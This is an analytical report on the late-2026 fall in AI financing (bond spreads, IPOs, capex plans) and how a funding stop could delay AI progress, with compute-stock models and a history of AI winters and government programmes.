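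Money and physical supply can limit different companies at the same time. Barr, quoted in Richter (2026), *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, says the cost of capital has risen significantly for firms with weaker credit that rely on outside funding. A neocloud might have a finished building and a grid connection but no lender willing to finance the chips, while a hyperscaler has the money but is waiting for power. If the hyperscaler takes over the neocloud's site, the chips still get installed, perhaps a few months late, and the main effect of the lack of funding is that a different company owns them.

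## The fall in AI financing in late 2026

AI companies' share prices began to fall in October 2026, and the companies with the weakest finances soon had to pay far more to borrow. By early December there was little sign that anyone was buying less compute. Lower share prices and more expensive loans slow AI research only if they leave laboratories with fewer chips than they would otherwise have, and that can take a year or more.

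### From the record high to early December

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached its record high on 6 October, and investors began selling soon afterwards, according to CNA (2026). In mid-October, a chart of the rising yields on CoreWeave's bonds spread widely online. Investing News Network (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares and bonds then fell sharply, and AI shares fell around the world, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell.

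Companies with low credit ratings found few lenders. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited in 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026), leveraged debt for AI (high-yield bonds and similar loans to risky borrowers) came to only $5 billion in October. One company, Volta Infrastructure Holdings, borrowed all of it, at a yield of more than 11%.

Selling shares was difficult too. Firmus, an Australian company that rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI and Meta, withdrew its stock-market listing two weeks before trading was due to start. It had hoped to raise about US$5 billion at A$11 a share, and its advisers reportedly tested prices as low as A$5.50, according to Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float*. KBC's *Nvidia-backed AI data centre firm scraps landmark listing over market fears* reports that the pension fund UniSuper declined to take part because it thought Firmus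 was overvalued and would need more debt.

OpenAI had sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, but had secured only about $11 billion around the deadline at the end of October, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI zažilo nečekanou věc*, which cites the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal. The lower valuation was still well above the $852 billion of its previous round in March.

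On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest initial public offering on record. The shares, priced at $83 each, rose 17% on 19 November, their first day of trading, and fell 9% the next day. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that the company raised more than $120 billion, though estimates vary.

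The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% in the week to 20 November, including 5.3% on the Friday, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) gives the same closing level. The 10.4% weekly loss in trend's *US-Börsen tiefrot* is for the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index of large companies.

Prices recovered briefly and then fell again. On 25 November Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the issue price. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%. The cost of insuring lenders against a default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX or CoreWeave reached a record. Shares rebounded strongly at the end of the month, and by 1 December Anthropic was up about 14%, apparently measured from its issue price.

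The rebound did not last. The Nasdaq fell another 2.4% on 4 December after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* adds that this revenue had barely changed in two months.

### Why investors pulled back

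The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and by November ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5%. An investor who can earn that much at very little risk will demand a higher return from a data centre. Higher rates also reduce the present value of distant profits. At 3% interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents today, and at 5% it is worth 61 cents. But rising rates cannot explain the two worst days of November, because the ten-year yield fell on both the 5th and the 20th as investors moved money from shares into government bonds.

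Some lenders had lent as much to AI as they wanted to. AI companies issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, says debt investors' books "have become full". A bank can reach its limit for one industry while still believing the industry will do well. Several banks are making room by selling loans or insuring them. In a typical insurance deal, the bank passes on 20% to 50% of a loan's risk and gives up 50% to 70% of what it expects to earn on the insured part. Insurance makes AI lending less profitable but lets banks do more of it.

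Shareholders were also losing patience with the cost. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that only 16% of the fund managers Bank of America surveyed in November wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. More than half expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

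The elections added a political risk, because data centres' use of power and water had been a campaign issue and the Democrats' victory made limits on construction more likely. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports an estimate by UBS analysts that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. A pause would hold back compute even if every developer were fully funded, and it would also make lenders more cautious. If less compute than planned arrives in 2028, it may therefore be hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to funding.

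Nvidia contributed to the alarm because it finances so many of its customers. Its chief executive resigned in November and returned on the 23rd, and Weinberg reports that his departure made investors worry about the company's future as a financier. Nvidia has since said that it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Some neoclouds would struggle to get loans at all if Nvidia stopped guaranteeing their revenue.

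None of these reports measures how much each cause contributed. Bond prices give some indication, because a general rise in interest rates affects all borrowers, while doubts about AI affect some borrowers much more than others.

### How much more borrowers have to pay

A bond's spread is its yield minus that of a comparable government bond. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports a Reuters analysis of 110 AI-related bonds over the three months to early December.

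| Borrower | Rise in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, with a data centre leased to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Data-centre projects in general | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Galaxy, with a data centre leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, bonds without security | 5.57 |

(The figures for groups and for CoreWeave are medians.)

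Lenders have become choosier about who will repay them. A change in interest rates alone would have left the spreads about the same. Black Pearl and Galaxy both lease out data centres, but Galaxy's spread rose almost five times as much, probably because its tenant is CoreWeave rather than Amazon. Lenders also worry about late openings. S&P downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute after delays to a power line pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028.

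The extra borrowing cost is trivial for the strongest hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of bonds in 2027. If higher interest rates and wider spreads together added a percentage point to the cost of all that debt, they would pay an extra $4.4 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of the $1,163 billion that Bank of America thinks their capex could reach in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

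CoreWeave's 18% yield is far higher, but the company doesn't pay that rate on money it has already borrowed. Suppose a bond pays $9 a year and returns $100 after five years. If investors sell it until the price drops to $72, the next buyer earns about 18% a year, while the company still pays $9. The high yield hurts the company only when it needs a new loan of the same kind. On a new $10 billion loan, it would owe $1.8 billion a year in interest.

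CoreWeave has told investors that it does not intend to take out unsecured loans at current yields through 2027. It expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which is secured on Nvidia chips and covers more than 90% of the related capital spending. On 30 November its banks also began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. CoreWeave can therefore keep buying chips as long as a customer with good credit promises to pay for them. Lenders may want more interest or faster repayment from a neocloud without such customers, and Morgan Stanley expects projects with low-rated tenants to have the most trouble.

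An investor can insure a company's debt with a contract called a credit default swap. In October, five-year insurance on Oracle's debt cost a record 3.25% of the insured amount per year, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Insurance on the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta also reached record prices, but these were much lower, so investors were not treating a default by those companies as likely. Oracle owes far more than they do relative to the cash it generates.

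Meanwhile, the large companies kept borrowing. By November, hyperscalers had sold more bonds in 2026 than the $250 billion Goldman had forecast for the whole year. In late October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Oracle raised about $20 billion in early November, half of it by selling shares.

Even Meta had to work harder to raise money. Its bankers called about 500 institutional investors over two days before it sold $15 billion of bonds on election day, and the longest-dated bonds paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government bonds. According to El Balad's *ميتا تكشف تحولا في سوق ديون التكنولوجيا*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Meta promised not to sell more unsecured bonds before the second quarter of 2027. Meta also plans to raise $95 billion through securities that its suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom will support, although investors have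 begun to worry about supplier finance.

Lending through smaller channels did shrink. Sales of US securities backed by data-centre leases and mortgages were 19.9% lower in the three months to early November than a year earlier. But these sales totalled only $21.9 billion for the year, less than a tenth of what the hyperscalers borrowed.

### Has anyone bought less compute?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter ended before the sell-off began, so the companies' later spending plans are better evidence of its effect. In late October, three weeks after the market's peak, they expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, compared with $720 to $745 billion in July. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure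 by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money.

Early plans for 2027 also show spending rising. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, intends to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, after total investment of $88.1 billion this year. It may have to scale back, because plans this large depend heavily on investors and the cost of insuring SpaceX's debt is at a record high. The four largest companies will probably give their first detailed figures for 2027 with their results in January and February. These will be their first full plans since the worst of the fall in financing, and will show whether the fund managers were right to expect a cut.

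Chip orders showed no decline either. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, more than double the figure of a year earlier. Sales lag behind orders, but Dell, which builds AI servers, also raised its revenue forecast for the year for the third time. Dell's shares still fell, and Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* quotes an analyst who says that good forecasts no longer lift sentiment. Demand from business customers is harder to judge. None of the 180 senior technology executives at large US companies surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence planned to cut their AI budgets, but the survey ran between May and July, before the fall in financing.

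Firmus is the clearest case of a project at risk for lack of money. It had planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds on buying and installing servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia. It is now looking for private capital to keep its five data centres on schedule. If it can't raise enough, OpenAI and Meta will lose some of the compute they expected by 2028, unless another company takes over the sites.

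Other deals stalled for different reasons. Banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia days after the United States began to require export licences for such shipments, a problem that cheaper credit would not have solved.

The leading laboratories also showed no sign of cutting their compute budgets. Anthropic keeps the money from its share sale whatever happens to the price afterwards, so a lower price matters only if it wants to sell more shares. To raise $10 billion, it would have to issue about 120 million shares at $83, or about 135 million at the low of $73.85. New money would have been more expensive at that low, but Anthropic could still have raised it.

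OpenAI is in a weaker position. If it raised only the $11 billion it had secured, it would fall $19 billion short of its original target. That shortfall equals about five months of its expected cash burn for 2026, but OpenAI still has money from March and does not need to cut research immediately. Its flat revenue is at least as serious. Its revenue target was about a quarter higher than $50 billion, which implies that it is earning some $12 billion a year less than it planned to by now, and the gap will widen if sales stay flat. Weak sales may also lead investors to offer less in the next round.

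### New models and AI timelines

The leading laboratories kept releasing models while the market fell. On 26 November the AI newsletter thezvi discussed OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as well as Google's Gemini Neon, which early users praised for its coding and its analysis of experiments.

These releases are a lagging indicator, because the laboratories trained the models on chips paid for long before October. If a developer failed to get a loan for a data centre in November 2026, the missing compute would not be noticeable until late 2027 or 2028, because data centres take so long to build. The effect on new models would appear some months after that. Good new models in late 2026 are therefore evidence that past spending worked, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the effect of the sell-off.

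A laboratory can react faster by moving chips from experiments to paying customers, which might slow its research within months. The public would probably not notice, because laboratories rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

Few people have drawn conclusions about AI timelines from the fall in financing. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) argues that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution, but he manages bond investments and is writing about the industry's growth in general. Croucher thinks that AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it fail. He compares the AI boom to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, after which many companies went bankrupt and left behind networks that people later used. The comparison is less reassuring for AI research than for AI products, because fibre-optic cable stays useful for decades, whereas a laboratory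 that gets cheap chips from a bankrupt neocloud will soon need newer ones.

Pretentious Penguin (2026) posted *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* on a forum the day after the November low in the Nasdaq's weekly figures. The short post suggests that superintelligence might be likely within one to five years if investment continued, but that investors might for now refuse to pay for the compute. It gives no estimate, and nobody had replied to it. Thezvi's newsletter of the same week uses "Timelines have never been shorter" as the heading of its humour section.

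## How long a funding stop would delay progress

A funding stop would cut purchases of AI chips, but the existing chips would keep running. Because chips work for several years, even reduced purchases can add to total compute, though it would grow more slowly than the laboratories had planned. The delay to an intelligence explosion would depend mainly on how long purchases stay low and how close AI is to doing research by itself when they fall.

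### Buying fewer chips is not the same as losing them

Suppose a laboratory owns 100 units of compute and bought 60 of them in the past year. Its stock has grown 2.5-fold, from 40 to 100. This is slightly faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives for OpenAI. The table shows what happens next if no chips wear out.

| Purchases | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
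|---|---|---|---|
| Growing as before | 250 | 625 | 1,562 |
| Frozen at 60 a year | 160 | 220 | 280 |
| Halved to 30 a year | 130 | 160 | 190 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With half the purchases, the laboratory still ends up with almost twice its starting compute, but it was on course for nearly 16 times as much as it started with. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, which ties progress to compute growth, frozen purchases would support about half the old pace of progress in the first year, a third in the second and a quarter in the third.

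If funding returned after three years and the stock again grew 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory would stay behind the old trend by about 23 months if purchases had been frozen, 28 months if they had been halved and 36 months if they had stopped. If purchases stayed at 60 units a year permanently, the delay would keep growing. The laboratory would reach 250 units a year and a half late, and 625 units almost seven years late.

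Freezing the budget delays progress less than freezing the number of chips. If the same money bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, it would buy 84 units in the first year, 118 in the second and 165 in the third, and the stock would reach about 466 after three years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a voluntary pause, in which a laboratory stops research while its compute keeps growing. The laboratory resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped, so it makes up some of the lost time. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the paper's formula implies that a one-year pause delays a milestone one year away by about six months, and a milestone three years away by only five weeks. A funding stop instead delays the most distant milestones most, because the researchers keep working but their compute falls further behind the trend.

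### Would a crash break the growth?

A reader of Benjamin Todd's writing argued that a crash in AI shares would badly hurt AI development. AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would interrupt the growth in investment and probably in the workforce too. The reader thought the iPhone would have been much less vulnerable, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

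Todd agreed that AI would slow a lot if investment fell significantly and stayed down. But he thought shares could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenues tend not to depend on the economic cycle. He admitted that this had seemed more plausible when he first wrote it, before capital spending grew so large relative to revenue and companies borrowed so much to fund it.

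The latest quarterly accounts still partly support him. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, which PYMNTS Intelligence calculates was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated. If they had relied only on their pooled operating cash and spent it on nothing else, they would have had to cut this spending by 14%, but it would still have been almost 90% higher than a year earlier.

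Todd also pointed out that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. The reader then changed their mind about the danger of a loop in which lower investment leads to weaker AI and then to still lower investment. If models keep improving for two years after a cut, the improvement may bring investors back before the shortage arrives.

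Algorithmic progress would slow later still. A commenter under Nesov's essay *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, partly because companies would learn to make better use of what they had.

A comment under *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that a burst bubble might leave 2031 models with as little as a third of the compute they would have under an optimistic projection. If compute grew at its recent rate of about 3.55-fold a year, laboratories could make up the shortfall in about ten months. If growth slowed to 1.55-fold a year, as it may at the end of the decade, they would need two and a half years.

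The leading laboratories would probably also keep pursuing automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A company with that plan and some $131 billion in hand has good reason to cut other spending first. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) likewise describes technology leaders as undeterred in early December, although it says AI investment should cool in 2027. Their determination would protect the research programme from cuts, but the laboratories would still need money to expand their compute.

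### What would soften a stop

Signed contracts keep some purchases going after investors lose interest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report on a confidential prospectus. According to that report, Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the compute spending it expected over a decade, or would have to pay for the compute even if it didn't use it. Suppliers also have orders to fill. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports Moody's finding that customers have booked almost all the 2027 and 2028 supply of memory for AI systems.

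But a contract delivers compute only if the buyer can pay and the builder can finish. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Fakti.bg's *US $10 trillion AI infrastructure boom is cracking*, citing the Financial Times, reports delays at several Oracle sites meant for OpenAI and says that customers may be able to abandon their contracts if delays are long. In a slump, a customer short of money might use such a delay to get out of its contract.

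A laboratory could also move chips from customers to research, but the gain would be limited. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Giving researchers all the customers' chips would increase research compute by about 40%, or four to five months' growth in the example, and the company would lose its revenue.

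A laboratory short of money would more likely move chips from research to serving customers. In the same half-year, Anthropic used $2.4 billion of compute to serve customers, earned $16.3 billion from them, and could not meet all the demand. If it had moved a further tenth of its total compute to customers at the same prices, it would have earned about $6 billion more, enough to cover two thirds of its compute bill. Research would have slowed immediately, but the company could have used the money to buy more chips.

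Bankrupt owners are another possible source of compute. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that companies rich enough to survive a crash could buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps even speed up their research. These purchases wouldn't add to the world's stock of chips, and they would help most if the chips were idle. A neocloud that fails because its tenants stop paying leaves idle chips, but one that fails because it can't refinance its loans may still have tenants using every chip. There was little idle capacity to buy in mid-November 2026, when companies that rent out chips still had customers lined up for years (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

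Finally, a cash-rich company could take over a struggling laboratory, with its researchers and contracts. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* shows that money is unevenly spread. The head of the neocloud Nebius called some of his sources of capital "temporarily closed", while Microsoft still had cash left over after $45 billion of capital spending in one quarter. Mint also expects scarce capital and local opposition to limit how much rivals build, which would let the large cloud companies spend less. A takeover might therefore save a laboratory's research team without restoring its planned spending.

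### What would make it worse

Some of these remedies cause problems later. By Anthropic's figures, a laboratory loses nearly seven dollars of sales for each dollar of compute it takes away from customers. Those sales would have helped to pay for the next chips, and customers who move to a rival may not come back.

Researchers might leave too. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years, which raised $23 billion between them. But this happened in a boom, when investors would fund a laboratory with nothing to sell. Fewer than 35% of the 29 had released a commercial product. In a slump, researchers would find it harder to start a company, and some who had left might return to the large laboratories. A fall in the number of people entering the field could do more harm, though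 the effect would take years to appear.

If suppliers cancel factory expansions, the industry may be unable to recover quickly when investors return. The laboratory that bought nothing for three years would need 150 units in the fourth year to resume its old growth, two and a half times the most it had ever bought in a year. Suppliers that had cut back to match low orders might be unable to make that many.

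Chips also wear out or become too inefficient to be worth running. Transformer reports that developers may expect an AI data centre to last only three to five years. Because the stock in the example has grown so fast, 60 of the 100 units are less than a year old, 24 are between one and two years old, and only 16 are older. If every chip lasts exactly four years and purchases stop, 94 units remain after one year, 84 after two, 60 after three and none after four.

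With purchases frozen at 60 units a year, the stock levels off at 240 after three years, because new chips then only replace old ones. The laboratory never reaches the 250 units it would have had within a year on the old trend. With purchases halved, the stock peaks at 150 after three years and falls to 120 after four. Ageing therefore matters little in a stop of a year or two but a great deal in a longer one. A laboratory that cannot afford new chips could run its old ones for longer, but it would have more breakdowns and use more electricity for each computation.

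### What the dot-com crash left behind

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. It was only doubling each year, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, whom Transformer interviewed. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. But capacity built for one year of expected growth would last more than three years at the actual rate, so internet traffic could keep growing even while investors stayed away.

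A crash in AI would leave less behind than a crash in telecoms, because chips age faster than fibre. Much of the cost of a cable network goes into digging and laying ducts, which last for decades, and a company can replace the fibre inside them fairly cheaply. Servers make up about 70% of the cost of a large training system, according to figures in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*. If chips lasted four years and demand took three years to catch up with a surplus, most of the chips' working life would be over.

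The buildings and grid connections would last longer and would make the next expansion faster. Moody's reports that getting a grid connection can take up to ten years in some European hubs.

It is less clear whether unwanted training centres could serve customers instead. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard professor whom Transformer also interviewed, thinks many of them are too far from users to respond quickly. One of the site's readers disagrees. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer, so the extra distance would hardly matter for most uses of a chatbot.

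### A crash as cause and as evidence

After a crash, one might expect advanced AI to arrive later for two reasons. The crash may delay progress by cutting purchases. It may also be evidence that the technology is harder to develop than investors believed, in which case progress would have been slow even with their money.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has described how a technical obstacle could cause a crash. Investors expect regular advances, so share prices could collapse if researchers can't quickly get past it. Extra funding would then do little to restore the old pace of progress. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Bengio nevertheless considers a stall unlikely.

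A forecaster can estimate the two effects separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 20% chance of a technical wall, and expects a crash with 80% probability if the wall exists and 40% if it doesn't. In 100 such situations, 16 crashes would occur with a wall and 32 without one, so after a crash the chance of a wall is one in three. If a wall would delay AI by ten years, the crash raises her expected delay from a wall by about 16 months. She would then add any delay from lost funding.

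She should change her mind less if the crash has an obvious financial cause, such as higher interest rates. A crash could also happen because customers are slow to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if it fails to generate revenue.

Direct measurements of AI are better evidence about the technology than share prices are. In late 2026 time horizons were still lengthening and laboratories were still releasing better models, so the fall in financing was little reason to suspect a technical barrier. Without such a barrier, almost all the delay would come from the lack of money. Anyone who had already adjusted a forecast for disappointing test results would need to avoid counting those results again when the market reacted to them.

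### Why the date of the stop matters

Suppose that effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic quality, has to grow 1,000-fold before AI can do most AI research. If a laboratory's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, it reaches that level in about 3.2 years. If it buys no more chips, all the growth has to come from algorithms, which takes about eight and a half years if the rate of algorithmic progress halves after two and a half years, in line with the commenter's guess. The laboratory's existing chips would wear out long before then, so a complete stop this early would prevent it from reaching the goal. It would need at least enough money to replace them.

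If effective compute has to grow only 1.5-fold, the same stop causes little delay. The laboratory would need about four months without buying more compute, compared with a little over two months on the old trend. Chips already on order could remove even that delay. Moving chips from research to customers to raise money is the bigger danger at this stage. If the laboratory halved its research compute, effective compute would have to grow threefold from the new level, which would take more than ten months even if algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

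A funding stop after AI has taken over the research may have even less effect, provided that self-improvement can continue on a fixed stock of chips. In the earlier example with r equal to 2, all the doublings of software efficiency happen within 21 months. If its chips last four years, a laboratory that bought no new ones would still have at least 84% of its compute by then. It would need enough revenue to pay for electricity, upkeep and any rent or debt on the chips, but not for expansion. If r is below 1, or if experiments become the bottleneck, progress on the existing chips slows and the laboratory needs new ones again.

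Investors might also change their minds if they saw research speeding up, and a government might pay even if investors didn't. But new data centres would take about two years to build, so they would probably open too late to affect a software explosion that was over in 21 months. The money would matter much more if progress had slowed for lack of chips.

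## Government funding: past cuts and possible replacement

Governments paid for most early AI research and cut their support sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. The field lost people and probably several years of work as a result, but this did little to delay human-level AI, because the computers of the time were far too weak for it. If private investors withdrew today, a government could in principle replace them. A programme as large as Apollo would roughly match what the biggest AI builders need from outside lenders and investors, but the main public programmes announced up to 2025 were much smaller.

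### The AI winters

Most of the US government's AI money came from DARPA, the military's research agency, and other parts of the Defense Department, according to a National Academies history. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s. A disproportionate share went to MIT and Stanford, the two leading centres for AI, according to Communications of the ACM.

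Moravec (1998) writes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their funders by 1960. But the Soviet Union had surprised Americans by launching the first satellite in 1957, so the US government kept up moderate support for AI in case it suddenly worked.

By 1970 the field looked even less promising, and politics made matters worse. The Mansfield Amendment of November 1969 required defence research to have a clearer military purpose, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*. Support for military research then fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. The main AI laboratories survived on small grants from science agencies and companies, and used ageing equipment. Stanford's laboratory got a slightly faster computer in the late 1970s only because the manufacturer donated it.

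In Britain, a single report led to many of the cuts in AI funding. The Science Research Council, which paid for academic AI, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, traces the request to quarrels among senior staff at Edinburgh, one of the country's two main AI centres. An archive page on the report (Lighthill, 1972, *Lighthill Report*) adds that Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer.

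Lighthill presented his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He supported research on automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but strongly criticized basic work on robotics and language. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered this supposedly independent review from the start. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs.

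British academics lost confidence in AI for about a decade. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) blames Lighthill's report for drastic cuts around the world. Howe, who ran the Edinburgh department for almost twenty years, thinks Lighthill's report had less effect in the United States, where military budgets were already falling for other reasons.

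Lighthill later claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh. He was defending his own work, but the smaller department did produce David Warren's version of the programming language Prolog. Warren developed it while money was short, and it strongly influenced Japan's next attempt to build intelligent computers.

### The public programmes of the 1980s

That attempt was the Fifth Generation project, which Japan announced in 1981. It aimed to build powerful computers for logical reasoning, and the government spent more than ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) on it over about ten years. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy specialised ones. The announcement had more effect abroad, where it alarmed governments into funding AI again.

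The British response was the Alvey programme, which began in 1983. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) puts its five-year budget at £350 million, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The programme covered microelectronics and software as well as AI. Edinburgh's academic staff in AI grew from 4 to 15, so funding could rebuild a department within a few years.

Turning research into products was harder. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, who directed the programme until 1987, credits it with training skilled people and getting universities and companies to work together, but admits that few new products had succeeded commercially. He blames this partly on Britain's high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing in the researchers' inventions.

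The US programme was larger. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on Strategic Computing, which covered chips, computer design and AI software, before the programme collapsed. It promised a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, named such applications because Washington would pay for them. His colleague Robert Kahn thought it foolish to promise particular results from uncertain research, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. When the AI work fell short of its goals in the late 1980s, DARPA cut it and gave priority to faster computers.

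*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's detailed history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. One obstacle was the enormous amount of common-sense knowledge the software would have needed, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions among the uncertainties of the period. Another was weak computers. Moravec estimates that a robot needs about 100 MIPS (million instructions per second) to follow a road. A typical research workstation of the mid-1980s provided about one.

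DARPA tried again in the 2000s, when far more powerful computers were cheap, with a series of races for driverless vehicles called the Grand Challenges. *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) credits these races with leading to the first self-driving cars.

### What did the cuts delay?

Moravec argues that AI lost about thirty years because shrinking budgets kept its programs at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) while general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that could read text and recognise speech soon followed.

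He supports this with computer chess, which never suffered the same shortage. Winning programs brought computer makers free publicity, so IBM, Cray and others lent their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer.

Robin Hanson doubted that chess was representative of AI research as a whole. In an exchange with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess and speech recognition because they thought computing power limited progress on them. They chose problems on which they thought programs lacked knowledge. If they were right, faster machines would have helped them much less. Moravec thought they were badly mistaken, arguing that most human intelligence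 is unconscious and needs a great deal of both computing and knowledge.

Lack of money explains only part of the freeze. Moravec writes that researchers kept using weak machines partly out of habit, and that some leaders of the field thought the early computers were powerful enough. Many researchers also preferred a small computer of their own to a share of a large one.

Hanson therefore asked why the field had not given its computers to a few researchers and fired the rest. Moravec replied that giving everything to 1% of the sites would have multiplied their computing power by 100 and gained about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. He then made a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year, human-level AI needs a million times the power of a baseline workstation, and the total computing budget stays the same however many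 researchers share it.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which the hardware is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

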